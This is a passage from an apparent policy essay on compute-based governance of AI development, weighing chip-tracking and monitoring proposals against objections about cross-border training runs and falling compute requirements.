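The monitoring proposals don't attempt total control, however. Shavit leaves out consumer devices and small training runs. Aarne and Petrie expect some people to use small amounts of unregistered computing power, but argue that the system could still govern the most powerful models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* addresses distributed training by proposing to track chips from the factory onwards, so that inspectors don't have to find every secret data centre. All three proposals work only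 if frontier training needs very large numbers of specialised chips, as it still does.

Mueller's objection is stronger when a run crosses borders. To follow such a run, a government needs records from every country where a substantial part of it takes place, though it doesn't need to control all computing. One country that has enough chips and doesn't want to cooperate can leave a gap in those records, as country B did in the example. This problem is narrower than the one Mueller describes, and agreements among the few countries with large clusters could reduce it.

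His objection also grows stronger over time if a rule targets a fixed level of ability. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level falls by a factor of about three each year. If this continued for five years, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need about 4 × 10²³, less than Covenant-72B used. A rule meant to keep certain groups from getting today's frontier abilities would then have to cover networks of volunteers, whereas a rule for the largest runs at that time might still involve only a few owners.
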